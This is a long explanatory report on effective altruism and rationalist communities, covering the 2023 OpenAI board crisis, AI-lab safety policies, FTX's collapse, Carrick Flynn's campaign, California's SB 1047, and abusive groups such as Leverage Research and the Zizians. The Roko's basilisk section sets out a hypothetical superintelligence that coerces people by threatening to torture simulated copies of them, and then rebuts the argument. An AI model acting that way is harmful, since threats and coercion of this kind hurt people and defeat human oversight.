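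The directors' later accounts focus on Altman's honesty. Toner said in 2024 that he had withheld information for years and sometimes lied, and that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. According to Fortune (2024), she also denied that a technical advance had frightened the directors. In video testimony played at the 2026 trial, she described a pattern of behaviour with no single cause. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that McCauley testified about repeated crises and a culture in which others copied Altman's dishonesty. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, who had no known ties to effective altruism, complained that Altman told one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026).

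For at least a year, Sutskever had considered trying to remove Altman, and had been waiting until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly with him. At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He sent it by disappearing email because he feared it would leak.

His evidence had weaknesses. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and he didn't check her stories with the other people involved. He had accused Altman of misleading staff about a safety review of the model GPT-4 Turbo, but later realised he didn't know whether the review had taken place. He called the board inexperienced and its process rushed. Altman testified that there had been misunderstandings. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

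The law firm WilmerHale interviewed dozens of witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents for a committee of the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that a loss of trust led to the firing, not concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that the directors had acted within their powers but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The full findings remain unpublished, and the new board had good reasons to want the affair closed. The trial of Musk's claims didn't settle the matter either, because the jury rejected them as too late without ruling on their merits (Fortune, 2026).

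Effective altruism explains part of this. Toner and McCauley came to be on the board partly because the movement was one of the few places to find people who had thought about advanced AI and didn't work for a technology company. It may also explain how much they were willing to risk. Sutskever testified that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, Toner replied that this would be consistent with its mission. An ordinary company director would be unlikely to say that, but OpenAI's mission was to benefit humanity, and its directors had no duty to preserve the company at any cost.

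It explains neither the complaint, which came mainly from Sutskever and Murati, nor D'Angelo's vote, without which the removal would have failed. In *OpenAI #12*, the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls the coup story a false narrative spread largely by Altman's allies. He is hardly neutral, but the testimony mostly supports him. Still, safety and honesty overlap here, because directors who expected OpenAI to build something dangerous had more reason than most to insist on a chief executive who told them the truth.

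The day after the firing, the board discussed a merger with Anthropic that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge, but the talks ended almost immediately. Sutskever recalled that the other directors were more open to the merger than he was, and that Toner was the most supportive. According to Marketing AI Institute, Toner called this false and said she had not arranged the call.

The result was discouraging for anyone who had hoped to guide AI companies from the boardroom. The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but they couldn't make employees, investors or Microsoft accept it. Tallinn concluded that the world shouldn't rely on voluntary governance of this kind. During 2024 OpenAI dissolved two teams that worked on long-term risks. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on one of them, testified that she had worried about the new directors' lack of safety experience.

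### Did it make AI safer?

Safety research is the strongest evidence for the strategy, though even that is mixed. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed that they could train an AI on human preferences. A person compares two attempts at a task, a second program learns to predict which one people prefer, and the AI learns to do what that program scores highly. The researchers saw this as a step towards alignment. The same method later helped turn language models into ChatGPT, whose popularity led Google's managers to declare a "code red".

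There is also some evidence for a race to the top. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that tied stricter safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published a similar one in December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic's example was not the only influence, since the British government was also pressing companies for such policies. These policies may sometimes have changed what companies did. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of a model that had looked too dangerous in tests.

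Competition has changed the careful companies too. In 2025 Anthropic sought money from Gulf states, and Amodei told colleagues that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever profit from its success. Sutskever said in his deposition that whoever ends up in charge of advanced AI will most likely be very good at power, and that it would be very hard for a saint to reach that position. If he is right, having careful founders gives limited protection.

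In October 2026 The Economist judged that effective altruists had "probably accelerated" AI by creating more labs and therefore more competition. The editorial, which the Hindustan Times republished as *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, also praised the movement for predicting AI's rapid progress.

The best reply is that the race would have happened anyway. Google already owned DeepMind, Google researchers had invented the design behind modern language models, and computing power was getting cheaper. On this view, adding a careful company only slightly changed when powerful AI would arrive, but it gave safety researchers access to the best models and put people in the industry who would warn about it. In 2023, Altman added that starting early makes a slow takeoff more likely, because if developers wait while chips pile up, a later project can use them all at once and leap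 ahead. That argument became harder to accept once OpenAI set out to finance enormous numbers of new chips.

The reply works better for Anthropic than for OpenAI. The race was well under way by 2021, so adding Anthropic probably changed its speed less than OpenAI had. Google had kept its own chatbots from the public until ChatGPT pushed it to release one. The Economist is therefore probably right that the race sped up. It is much less clear whether the risk also rose, because nobody knows how safely AI would have been developed if Google alone had led the race.

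In June 2026 Anthropic called for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier AI, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Anthropic's founders had joined the AI race believing that no one could stop it. If governments can pause AI, that belief was too strong, although a warning from a leading AI company may be one reason they would now consider a pause.

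## Election money, the FTX collapse and the first AI bills, 2020–2024

While some members of these communities were building AI companies, others tried to get into government. Their first big attempt focused on pandemics, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, provided most of the money. He had already given $5.2 million to support Joe Biden in 2020. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, he conceded that effective altruists didn't really know what they were talking about in politics. But he thought anyone who wrote down guesses about the costs and effects of political spending would find the numbers very compelling.

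### An effective altruist runs for Congress

Carrick Flynn grew up poor in rural Oregon and lost his home to a flood as a child. He went to Yale Law School, worked abroad, and studied the risks of AI at Oxford, where he helped set up the Centre for the Governance of AI. He moved back to Oregon in 2020. In early 2022 he entered the Democratic primary for the state's new 6th congressional district, mainly because Congress had dropped a pandemic prevention plan he had helped write.

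Flynn offered voters a more ordinary platform. VanderHart (2022), in *What does a crypto tycoon want with Oregon’s new congressional district?*, found that his website put technology jobs, universal health care and bipartisanship above pandemics. The sympathetic host of *Podcast interview with Carrick Flynn* recalled knowing little during the campaign except that Flynn was against pandemics and wanted to spend money on stopping them.

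Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who made Open Philanthropy's pandemic grants and had been Flynn's boss at Oxford, urged EA Forum readers to donate to the campaign. Writing in a personal capacity, he guessed that $1 million in small donations would free Flynn from fundraising and raise his chance of winning by two percentage points. At that rate, a certain win would cost $50 million. Snyder-Beattie argued that people should give if they thought a win would do more good than $50 million in donations, and he thought it easily would.

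He cautiously estimated that Flynn would have a 1 in 500 chance of getting Biden's $65 billion pandemic plan through Congress, which is worth $130 million in expected spending. But he also allowed that spending on this scale might do as little as a tenth as much good per dollar, which could reduce the value to $13 million. The case therefore depended on Flynn achieving more than the cautious estimate assumed.

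Protect Our Future, a super PAC funded almost entirely by Bankman-Fried, spent far more than the small donors. (A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on an election but may not coordinate with the candidate.) Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried learns crypto donations don’t always win elections* put the PAC's spending on Flynn at $11.3 million and quoted a researcher who said this was several times the previous record for one group in one House primary.

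In April a super PAC close to Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, bought about $1 million of advertising for Flynn, although it normally stays out of primaries. Six rival candidates jointly condemned the decision, and one of Oregon's senators called it "flat-out wrong". The campaign arm of the Congressional Hispanic Caucus then spent about $1 million on Andrea Salinas, a state legislator. Protect Our Future spent more than $800,000 attacking her in the final days, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022).

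Salinas won in May with 37.0% of the vote. Flynn came second of nine with 18.5%, or 13,052 votes, so Protect Our Future had spent about $870 per vote. Salinas won the seat in November.

Opponents suspected that Bankman-Fried wanted a friend of cryptocurrency in Congress. Flynn said he had never spoken to Bankman-Fried, whose brother ran a group that lobbied for pandemic prevention, so the stated motive of preventing pandemics was probably real. But voters had good reason to question it, because Bankman-Fried was also spending more than half his working time on cryptocurrency regulation.

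### What members learned from Oregon

An effective altruist who had given Flynn the maximum donation drew seven mostly practical lessons in *Some potential lessons from Carrick's congressional bid*. The writer advised candidates to hold local office first, build recent ties to the district and vote in every election, since Flynn had voted in only two of the previous 30. The writer also found that Flynn was hurt by being "the crypto guy" but not by his connection to effective altruism. Opponents ignored his veganism and his articles on superintelligence.

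The writer guessed that more than 30% of American effective altruists would have at least a 20% chance of reaching Congress if they prepared properly. This was much too optimistic, given that Flynn had lost by two to one despite record spending on his behalf. The writer was more convincing in pointing out that some supporters had misread the betting odds. A betting market gave Flynn and Salinas about a 50% chance each, and these supporters concluded that the race would be close, so every dollar mattered. But the same odds would also fit a race likely to end in a landslide whose winner nobody could yet predict.

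A local Democratic organiser replied that the people in the discussion had shown little awareness of the local campaign. Federal records listed fewer than ten Oregonians outside Flynn's family as his donors, compared with more than 750 for Salinas. The organiser thought the attack advertisements were false, and that members would have done more for pandemic prevention by approaching Salinas after she won.

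Some members had been uneasy earlier. In the comments on Snyder-Beattie's appeal, one person asked others to think twice before posting anything local reporters could use. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, took this as a warning to critics and complained that the appeal read like marketing. He later accepted that he had read too much into the comment. But supporters do have an incentive to keep their doubts private during an election, which is awkward for a community that prizes open argument.

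### The collapse of FTX

In November 2022 a news report raised doubts about the finances of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money, but much of it was gone because Bankman-Fried had secretly moved it to Alameda. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

A jury convicted him a year later on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy, and in March 2024 Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Kaplan put the losses at about $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for lenders, according to the Associated Press's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026). The bankruptcy administrators later recovered enough to repay most customers the dollar value of their accounts in November 2022, with interest. Part of the money came from selling FTX's stake in Anthropic for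 about $1.3 billion. The repayments did not cover the rise in cryptocurrency prices after November 2022.

Bankman-Fried had publicly given about $40 million in the 2022 elections, mostly to Democrats. After the collapse, he told an interviewer that he had secretly given Republicans about as much. Two of his executives pleaded guilty to campaign finance offences, one after donating mainly to Democrats and the other to Republicans. ArcaMax's *FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried sentenced to 25 years in prison* quotes a prosecutor who called his donations the largest election crime in American history. However, none of the seven counts concerned campaign finance, because prosecutors had dropped that charge in a dispute over his extradition from the Bahamas. The appeals court that upheld his conviction in June 2026 did find that he had spent customers' money on political contributions.

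Effective altruists lost what had looked like their largest source of new money. The FTX Future Fund, a foundation advised by William MacAskill, had promised about $160 million in grants in 2022. Its whole team resigned the day before FTX filed for bankruptcy, and some grantees never received their money. The charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and 80,000 Hours agreed to return about $27 million. Open Philanthropy, now by far the largest funder, became more selective.

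The damage to membership is harder to measure. Rethink Priorities found that members' satisfaction with the community fell by half a point to one point on a ten-point scale, and that over 30% had lost substantial trust in its leaders. Responses to the EA Survey fell by about 42% between 2022 and 2024, though turnout also depends on how widely the survey is publicized. Time reported in 2023 that former colleagues of Bankman-Fried had warned several EA leaders about his honesty years earlier. An outside law firm found no evidence that anyone at the movement's main charity had known of the fraud, but leaders could have had reason to distrust him without knowing of it.

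### Double or nothing

Bankman-Fried had become rich through earning to give, after MacAskill persuaded him as a student to take a lucrative career. He called himself a utilitarian and was unusually frank about what he thought that implied. In Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (2022), the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of destroying everything, and keep playing double or nothing. Bankman-Fried said, with some caveats, that he would in the pure hypothetical. When Cowen suggested that this would end in nonexistence, he replied that it might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

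Each round multiplies the expected value by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02. After *n* rounds, the expected value is 1.02ⁿ Earths, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51ⁿ.

| Rounds | Chance that anything is left | Earths if every round is won | Expected number of Earths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1 in 840 | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1 in 706,000 | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

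The average keeps rising because the prize grows faster than the chance of winning it shrinks. Someone who cares only about expected value will accept every round, since each one looks good by itself, and will play until everything is gone. A gambler with the same odds who stakes 2% of his money each time will never lose all of it, and his wealth will tend to grow, though very slowly. This is the Kelly rule, named after the physicist John Kelly, and Bankman-Fried had argued that it was too cautious for people who meant to give their money away.

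Bankman-Fried argued that a second million dollars does much less for its owner than the first, but a second million malaria nets save about as many lives as the first. In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host, Rob Wiblin, said that betting $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for someone spending it on himself, but "not so crazy" for an altruist. Bankman-Fried completely agreed.

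This was poor advice even for a utilitarian. Wiblin mentioned in the same conversation that effective altruists already had about $46 billion committed and that the sum was growing much faster than they could spend it. Extra billions would go to weaker projects, so doubling the money would not double the good. Bankman-Fried thought the world could absorb at least $100 billion before extra money did much less good. Neither of them counted the harm a spectacular failure would do to everyone else in the movement.

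Being willing to gamble is also different from being willing to steal the money to gamble with. The best evidence connecting the two comes from Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had once dated Bankman-Fried. She testified that he didn't think rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" could be justified on utilitarian grounds. Ellison had pleaded guilty and hoped for a lighter sentence, but her account fits what he said in public. At Bankman-Fried's sentencing, Kaplan concluded that he knew he was doing wrong and had made "a very bad bet" about getting caught, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal rejected unanimously*.

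The New Republic offers a more cynical explanation, that Bankman-Fried's altruism disguised a pursuit of wealth and power. In messages to a journalist days after the collapse, he agreed that much of his talk about ethics had been a front. He was not a reliable witness by then, but many people have committed enormous frauds without being influenced by moral philosophy.

Effective altruists replied that they had warned against this in print. MacAskill pointed to passages in his own book and in Toby Ord's against doing serious harm for a good outcome. Two months before the collapse, Holden Karnofsky had published an essay arguing that trying to maximise anything is dangerous, and that the movement was safe mainly because most members didn't take its core idea to the limit. These texts show that the movement did not endorse fraud, but they could not stop a convinced utilitarian who trusted his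 own calculations more.

Such calculations are not a defence to fraud. Bankman-Fried argued on appeal that his investments had been sound and that customers would have got their money back. The judges ruled that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money, "regardless of how strongly he believed he might later return the money" (quoted in ABC News, *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court*, 2026).

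Sam Bankman-Fried's beliefs probably made the fraud easier to justify and the risks easier to admire. But they don't fully explain what he did, since thousands of people with similar beliefs gave away a tenth of their salaries and did not commit fraud.

### Staff in Washington

Members had also been funding policy advisers and congressional staff, a less public route into government than election spending. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $55 million to start a centre at Georgetown University that advises officials on AI and national security. In 2022 it became the main early funder of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which pays people with technical knowledge to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Congress employs few specialists, so an office that wants to write an AI bill has good reason to accept one whose salary Horizon pays.

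In October 2023 Politico described Horizon's fellows as part of a billionaire-backed network that was spreading worries about extinction through Washington. Critics told Politico that these worries drew attention away from present harms such as biased software. They also thought the network's influence would lead to licensing rules that favoured the leading companies, including Anthropic, in which Open Philanthropy's main donor had invested. Horizon and Open Philanthropy replied that the fellowship was independent of its funder and pushed no particular policy.

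That December, Politico reported that staff at RAND, a research institute with more than $15 million in recent Open Philanthropy grants, had helped draft parts of President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required companies to tell the government when they trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Donald Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Other interests also pay for congressional fellowships, and reporters could trace this money partly because Open Philanthropy publishes its grants. But the critics had a point about the concentration of funding. When one foundation pays for the research, the researchers and the aides who read their work, an official may hear the same view from several sources and mistake it for a consensus.

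### The 2023 letters

ChatGPT's success made AI a public issue. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. If the laboratories refused, the institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Elon Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and more than 30,000 others signed the letter.

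No company paused. Researchers who studied bias and surveillance objected that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and ignored what companies were already doing to people. Eliezer Yudkowsky refused to sign because he thought six months was far too little. In Time, he proposed an indefinite worldwide ban, which countries should enforce by airstrikes on illegal data centres if necessary. Many readers first heard of him through the sentence about airstrikes.

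In May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a single 22-word sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely, and Bengio both signed it. So did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, none of whom had signed the March letter.

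The statement did a great deal to make the worry respectable, since nobody could still say that only bloggers held it. But it made no demands, so a chief executive could sign it without giving anything up. It did not show whether the signatories would still agree once someone proposed a law.

### Effective accelerationism

An opposing movement, effective accelerationism or e/acc, had started on Twitter in 2022. Its followers chose the name to make fun of effective altruism. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google, promoted it under the pseudonym Beff Jezos until Forbes identified him in December 2023.

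Verdon argued from thermodynamics. He held that the universe tends to produce systems that capture and use more and more energy, that life and markets are examples, and that people should help the process along by building AI as fast as possible. But even if physics predicts this trend, that doesn't make the trend good, since a growing cancer also uses more and more energy. Many followers cared little about the theory and were drawn by a liking for technology and a dislike of regulators.

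Accelerationists had better arguments. In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen wrote in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that technology had lifted most of humanity out of poverty, and that delaying AI would cause deaths it could have prevented. Nick Bostrom had also considered the lives lost to delay but thought safety was worth the wait, so the two sides disagreed mainly about whether the risk was real. Accelerationists warned, too, that safety rules would leave AI in the hands of a few large companies and the governments that licensed them. Many rationalists had libertarian leanings and found this warning hard to dismiss. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, proposed, as a compromise, speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as vaccines and secure software.

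### California's SB 1047

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced the first American bill aimed mainly at catastrophes from frontier AI. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of its sponsors. In its final form, SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to:

- write, publish and follow a safety plan, and hire outside auditors every year from 2026
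- be able to shut the model down completely
- take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or cyberattacks causing at least $500 million in damage
- report safety incidents within 72 hours, and leave whistleblowers alone

The state's attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules.

Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill, as did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's investment firm opposed it, even though OpenAI's Altman and Google's Hassabis had signed the sentence about extinction the year before and the bill was an attempt to act on it. Anthropic asked for changes, got several of them, and then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs.

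Opponents argued that developers can't foresee every use of a model, and that the threat of lawsuits would stop companies from releasing models for anyone to download and modify. Wiener had narrowed the bill to meet such complaints, dropping a proposed new regulator and criminal penalties for lying to it. Critics also accused Dan Hendrycks, who led the Center for AI Safety, of writing a law that would bring customers to an AI testing company he had co-founded. He gave up his stake. Others pointed to the centre's grants from Open Philanthropy and from FTX. Ties to effective altruism had become a political liability about six months after the Oregon race, which had suggested they were harmless.

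Both houses of the legislature passed the bill in August by large majorities, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that it regulated models according to their size and cost instead of how people used them, and that it could give the public a false sense of security while smaller models did equal harm. His criticism of the thresholds is partly fair, since better methods keep reducing the computing power needed for a given ability. But new dangers were most likely to appear first in the largest models, and a bill that also covered small ones would have angered far more companies.

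In Oregon, a rich outsider's money had united local Democrats against Flynn, a candidate few of them knew. This time the movement was backing a respected local legislator, Wiener, and a union and famous scientists also supported his bill, SB 1047. But the bill's supporters lacked a large bloc of voters who would punish a governor for a veto, whereas the industry could threaten to take jobs elsewhere. They also had no party behind them. The movement had avoided party politics, which spared it some enemies but meant that few politicians owed it anything. Nancy Pelosi, whose allies had spent $1 million on Flynn, publicly opposed the bill, as did several other California Democrats in Congress.

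After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener. It makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but leaves out the vetoed bill's compulsory audits and duty to take reasonable care. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed.

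## Abusive groups, outside critics and scholarly studies, 2010–2025

Opponents of SB 1047 objected to its backers' ties to effective altruism. Harsher critics call the two communities a cult or say their ideology descends from eugenics. Several small groups in the milieu harmed their members, and prosecutors link one of them to a series of killings. These cases don't settle whether the milieu as a whole is a cult, because abusive groups can also form within churches and universities.

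### Roko's basilisk

Critics looking for cult-like behaviour often begin with Roko's post about a future AI that punishes people, which Yudkowsky deleted from LessWrong in 2010. Roko relied on timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's proposal for how to choose when someone else can predict your choice. Under this theory, two players who know they reason in the same way should cooperate without talking, because whatever one decides, the other will decide too. Roko applied the idea to players living at different times:

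1. A benevolent superintelligence would want people to have built it as early as possible, since many die during every day of delay.
2. People alive today can partly predict what it will do.
3. If they expect it to punish everyone who knew about it and didn't help, some of them will help.
4. It therefore has a reason to commit itself to the punishment, perhaps by torturing simulated copies of those people.

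By this reasoning, anyone who read the post became a target, because they now knew about the idea. Its nickname comes from the basilisk, a mythical creature that kills with a look.

Yudkowsky thought the last step failed because torturing people once the machine exists can't bring it into existence any sooner, so a benevolent machine would have no reason to do it. He added that people know far too little about a future machine for its particular decisions to influence them. The theory also suggests that people can protect themselves by never giving in to threats, since nobody would then have a reason to threaten them.

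Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject anyway, calling Roko an idiot. Roko had mentioned someone having nightmares, and Yudkowsky worried that some variant of the argument might work. Outsiders took the ban as a sign that the site's founder believed in the threat.

Few readers seem to have believed in it. In the 2016 LessWrong census, about a fifth of respondents had ever felt any anxiety about the idea, and more than half of those said they worried about everything. Serious distress was presumably rarer, but it did happen. Ziz LaSota, a blogger who later became notorious for other reasons, wrote that she had come to believe hostile AIs would torture her until the end of the universe if she kept trying to save the world.

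### Leverage Research

Leverage Research, which the philosopher Geoff Anders founded in 2011, did much more damage than the basilisk. The fullest account in this report comes from *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025), for which Ozy Brennan interviewed ten people connected with Leverage and similar groups. Brennan is a rationalist whose interviewees included former partners and the father of a child's best friend. Those ties probably made people more candid, but they also make Brennan less independent than an outside reporter.

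Leverage's researchers were trying to explain all of human psychology. They used their Connection Theory to chart how a person's goals and beliefs fit together. They combined this with "belief reporting", in which people resolved to tell the truth and then said what they "really" believed. Someone who was briefly irritated with a partner might report not loving them and end the relationship.

When the theory proved incomplete, some researchers turned to bodywork and came to think that mental processes could pass between people through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Over time, many of them took the occult more literally. Even deciding whose turn it was to fetch the groceries came to require working around other people's beliefs about magic. The organisation eventually split into factions that fought each other with rituals.

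Interviewees described "debugging" sessions of six hours or more, led by trainers who were having panic attacks themselves. The interviewees blamed no single person. Some of Leverage's research groups stayed fairly normal, including one that helped to start a cryptocurrency. But the groups kept their research secret from each other, so members of the healthier ones couldn't tell what was happening in the others. Leverage also provided many researchers with food, housing, therapy and friends, which made it hard for them to leave. The original organisation broke up in 2019, and two years later a former member, Zoe Curzi, published a long account of the psychological harm she had suffered there.

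### The Zizians

Outsiders gave the name "Zizians" to a loose circle around LaSota, who rejects both that name and the word "cult". LaSota studied computer engineering and moved to the Bay Area hoping to join the rationalists and effective altruists. Her friends were mostly transgender or non-binary, and they combined veganism and anarchism with a belief that the two halves of a brain can have different genders and conflicting aims. They accused MIRI and CFAR of discriminating against transgender women, misusing donations and ignoring animals. CFAR stopped inviting LaSota to its events, and in 2019, three years before the first killing, police arrested her and three others at a protest outside a CFAR retreat.

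| Date | Who died | Criminal case by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | Emma Borhanian, a member of the circle, in Vallejo, California | Two tenants charged with her murder; trial due in January 2027 |
| December 2022 | Richard and Rita Zajko, a retired-age couple, in Pennsylvania | Their daughter charged with murder in June 2026; she had earlier denied killing them |
| 17 January 2025 | Curtis Lind, a landlord, in Vallejo | A young data scientist charged with murder; he pleaded not guilty |
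| 20 January 2025 | David Maland, a Border Patrol agent, and Ophelia Bauckholt, a member of the circle, in Vermont | Bauckholt's companion charged over Maland's death; she pleaded not guilty, and prosecutors want the death penalty |

In the first case, prosecutors allege that tenants stabbed Lind repeatedly and that one of them put a sword through his chest, according to Open Vallejo's *Man accused of killing witness in Vallejo could face death penalty* (2025). Lind, who was 80, shot and killed Borhanian during the attack. Prosecutors charged the two surviving tenants with her murder on the theory that their attack had provoked the shot. Lind was due to testify against them when he was killed. Bauckholt died in the shootout that killed Maland, so two of the six dead, Borhanian and Bauckholt, belonged to the circle.

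No court is known to have convicted anyone of any of these killings by early December 2026. In December 2025, a judge suspended the case against one of the California tenants over the defendant's fitness for trial, according to Courthouse News' *Judge halts case against Zizian murder suspect over competency concerns* (2025). The data scientist accused of killing Lind had entered his plea at a hearing covered by VTDigger. In Vermont, a judge suspended deadlines because the evidence would include material from investigations in several places, WHYY reported in *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges*.

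The Zajkos' daughter had told the public in a 20-page handwritten letter that it was "being lied to", according to CBS News' *Daughter of Pennsylvania couple who died says in new "open letter"*. The charges against her, reported in VTDigger's *Zizian member tied to border patrol agent killing in Vermont now charged* (2026), came more than three years after the deaths. The prosecutor said she had not acted alone, according to The Banner.

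The known charges against LaSota are for lesser offences. She and two others were arrested in Maryland in February 2025. *'Zizian' cult member marked by beliefs about veganism, animal rights, gender identity* (Scolforo and Whittle, 2026) lists drug, gun and trespassing charges against the three. LaSota pleaded not guilty to a federal charge of having guns while a fugitive. In March 2026 a judge ordered a review of whether she was fit to stand trial.

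Brennan argues that the violence followed directly from the circle's ideas, above all its version of decision theory. LaSota's circle took the refusal to give in to threats, which had been a reason to stop worrying in the basilisk affair, and turned it into a rule that you should always escalate when someone threatens you. But a reputation for never backing down deters only people who know about it, and a border agent who stops a car doesn't know the driver's reputation.

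Brennan points out that the man accused of killing Lind seems to have had little contact with LaSota beyond reading her blog, which counts against the idea that a leader ordered the killing. However, the accused man also appears to have applied for a marriage licence with the woman now charged in Vermont, so he may have had personal as well as philosophical reasons. Brennan admits that any account of the group's inner life is speculative, and the courts have not yet established who did what.

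### Reports of sexual misconduct

In February 2023, Time reported that seven women had accused men connected to effective altruism of misconduct ranging from harassment to assault. A month later, Bloomberg Businessweek published similar accusations from women in the Bay Area's rationalist scene. A trustee of the movement's main British charity resigned after acknowledging that he was one of the men in Time's article. Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism replied that they already knew about most of the cases and had acted on them, for instance by banning accused men from events.

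Nobody has measured whether misconduct is more common in these communities than in universities, technology firms or other social scenes with a similar mix of people. But the way members live and work makes it harder to complain. A woman's housemate may also be her colleague and a friend of someone who decides on her next grant. Men also greatly outnumber women, especially among rationalists.

### How such groups go wrong

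Many readers of the Sequences came to believe they could learn to think far better than other people, fix their lives and join a small elite who would decide humanity's future. Brennan thinks this attracted people who wanted a trustworthy authority to remake them. They found ordinary people with useful but modest techniques, and some went looking for a group that promised more. Brennan adds that Yudkowsky showed little interest in leading such a group.

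Many of those most drawn to the promise were already mentally ill, unemployed or barely able to afford rent, and transgender people whose families had cut them off were especially likely to join. People with nowhere else to live are easier to mistreat and less able to leave.

Members spent enormous time analysing each other. One interviewee recalled tense ten-hour conversations about whether eating the last chip showed an intention to let down your comrades. At Black Lotus, a Burning Man camp with links to the community, the leader taught that people's choices always have hidden selfish motives. When a follower objected to his behaviour, the leader would consult several others and send one who agreed with him to talk to the objector. Several people have accused the leader of sexual abuse.

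Rationalists also admire "taking ideas seriously", which means acting on everything a belief implies, even when that looks strange. This helped some of them prepare early for Covid-19. The habit is dangerous when the idea is wrong, and more so when a member has borrowed it from someone who only seems to have thought hard about it. Brennan suggests reviving talk of "ethical injunctions", rules against things like murder that hold even when you have a good argument for breaking them. Yudkowsky had already defended such rules in 2008, but some readers preferred other parts of his work.

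### Was superintelligence a cause or a setting?

Belief in superintelligence made ordinary problems seem more important. Someone who thought that humanity might soon die out, and that their depression kept them from helping, could see ten hours of psychological debugging as a reasonable use of a day. One of Brennan's interviewees said the belief made small things seem very big, so that an argument about the dishes could feel as big as a gunfight with police. CFAR's director, Anna Salamon, told the New York Times in 2025 that expecting AI to bring either utopia or extinction was already part of the way to a doomsday cult.

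But belief in imminent superintelligence is not enough to turn a group abusive, since people in healthy groups believed the same things. Residents of Benton House, an early rationalist group house, also thought the future of the universe depended on them. One resident, Mike Blume, arrived depressed and unemployed, learned to program and recovered. Brennan found that groups with practical goals tended to do well, while those that mainly discussed their members' minds did badly. At Leverage, the harmful theories were about psychology, and Black Lotus borrowed much of its metaphysics from a role-playing game.

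The expectation of superintelligence might still raise the risk for everyone who holds it. Comparing rationalist groups with each other can't show this, since nearly all of them hold it. A researcher would need to compare them with similar groups of young, clever and isolated people who didn't expect superintelligence, and nobody has done that. Brennan also started from groups already known to have gone wrong. Read (2025), in *The Zizians and the Rationalist death cults*, asks why rationalism has been a breeding ground for groups like these. But one of Brennan's interviewees doubted there was anything to explain, since abuse and even murder happen everywhere and people notice them more when they come with an unusual philosophy.

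It is unclear whether the milieu's homicide rate is higher than the country's, because nobody knows how many members the milieu has. Four people outside the Zizian circle died between 2022 and 2025. If the allegations against the circle are true and the milieu had 10,000 members, that is 10 killings per 100,000 members a year, about twice the American homicide rate. With 50,000 members, it is 2 per 100,000, well below the American rate. One small circle also accounts for all of these killings.

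### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a much broader accusation. In a 2024 paper in the journal First Monday, they argue that the race to build human-level AI grew out of seven overlapping movements, whose initials spell TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect superhuman AI fairly soon, and cosmists, like Extropians, hope that humanity's descendants will spread through space. Gebru and Torres trace these ideas to eugenics, the attempt to improve the human race by influencing who has children.

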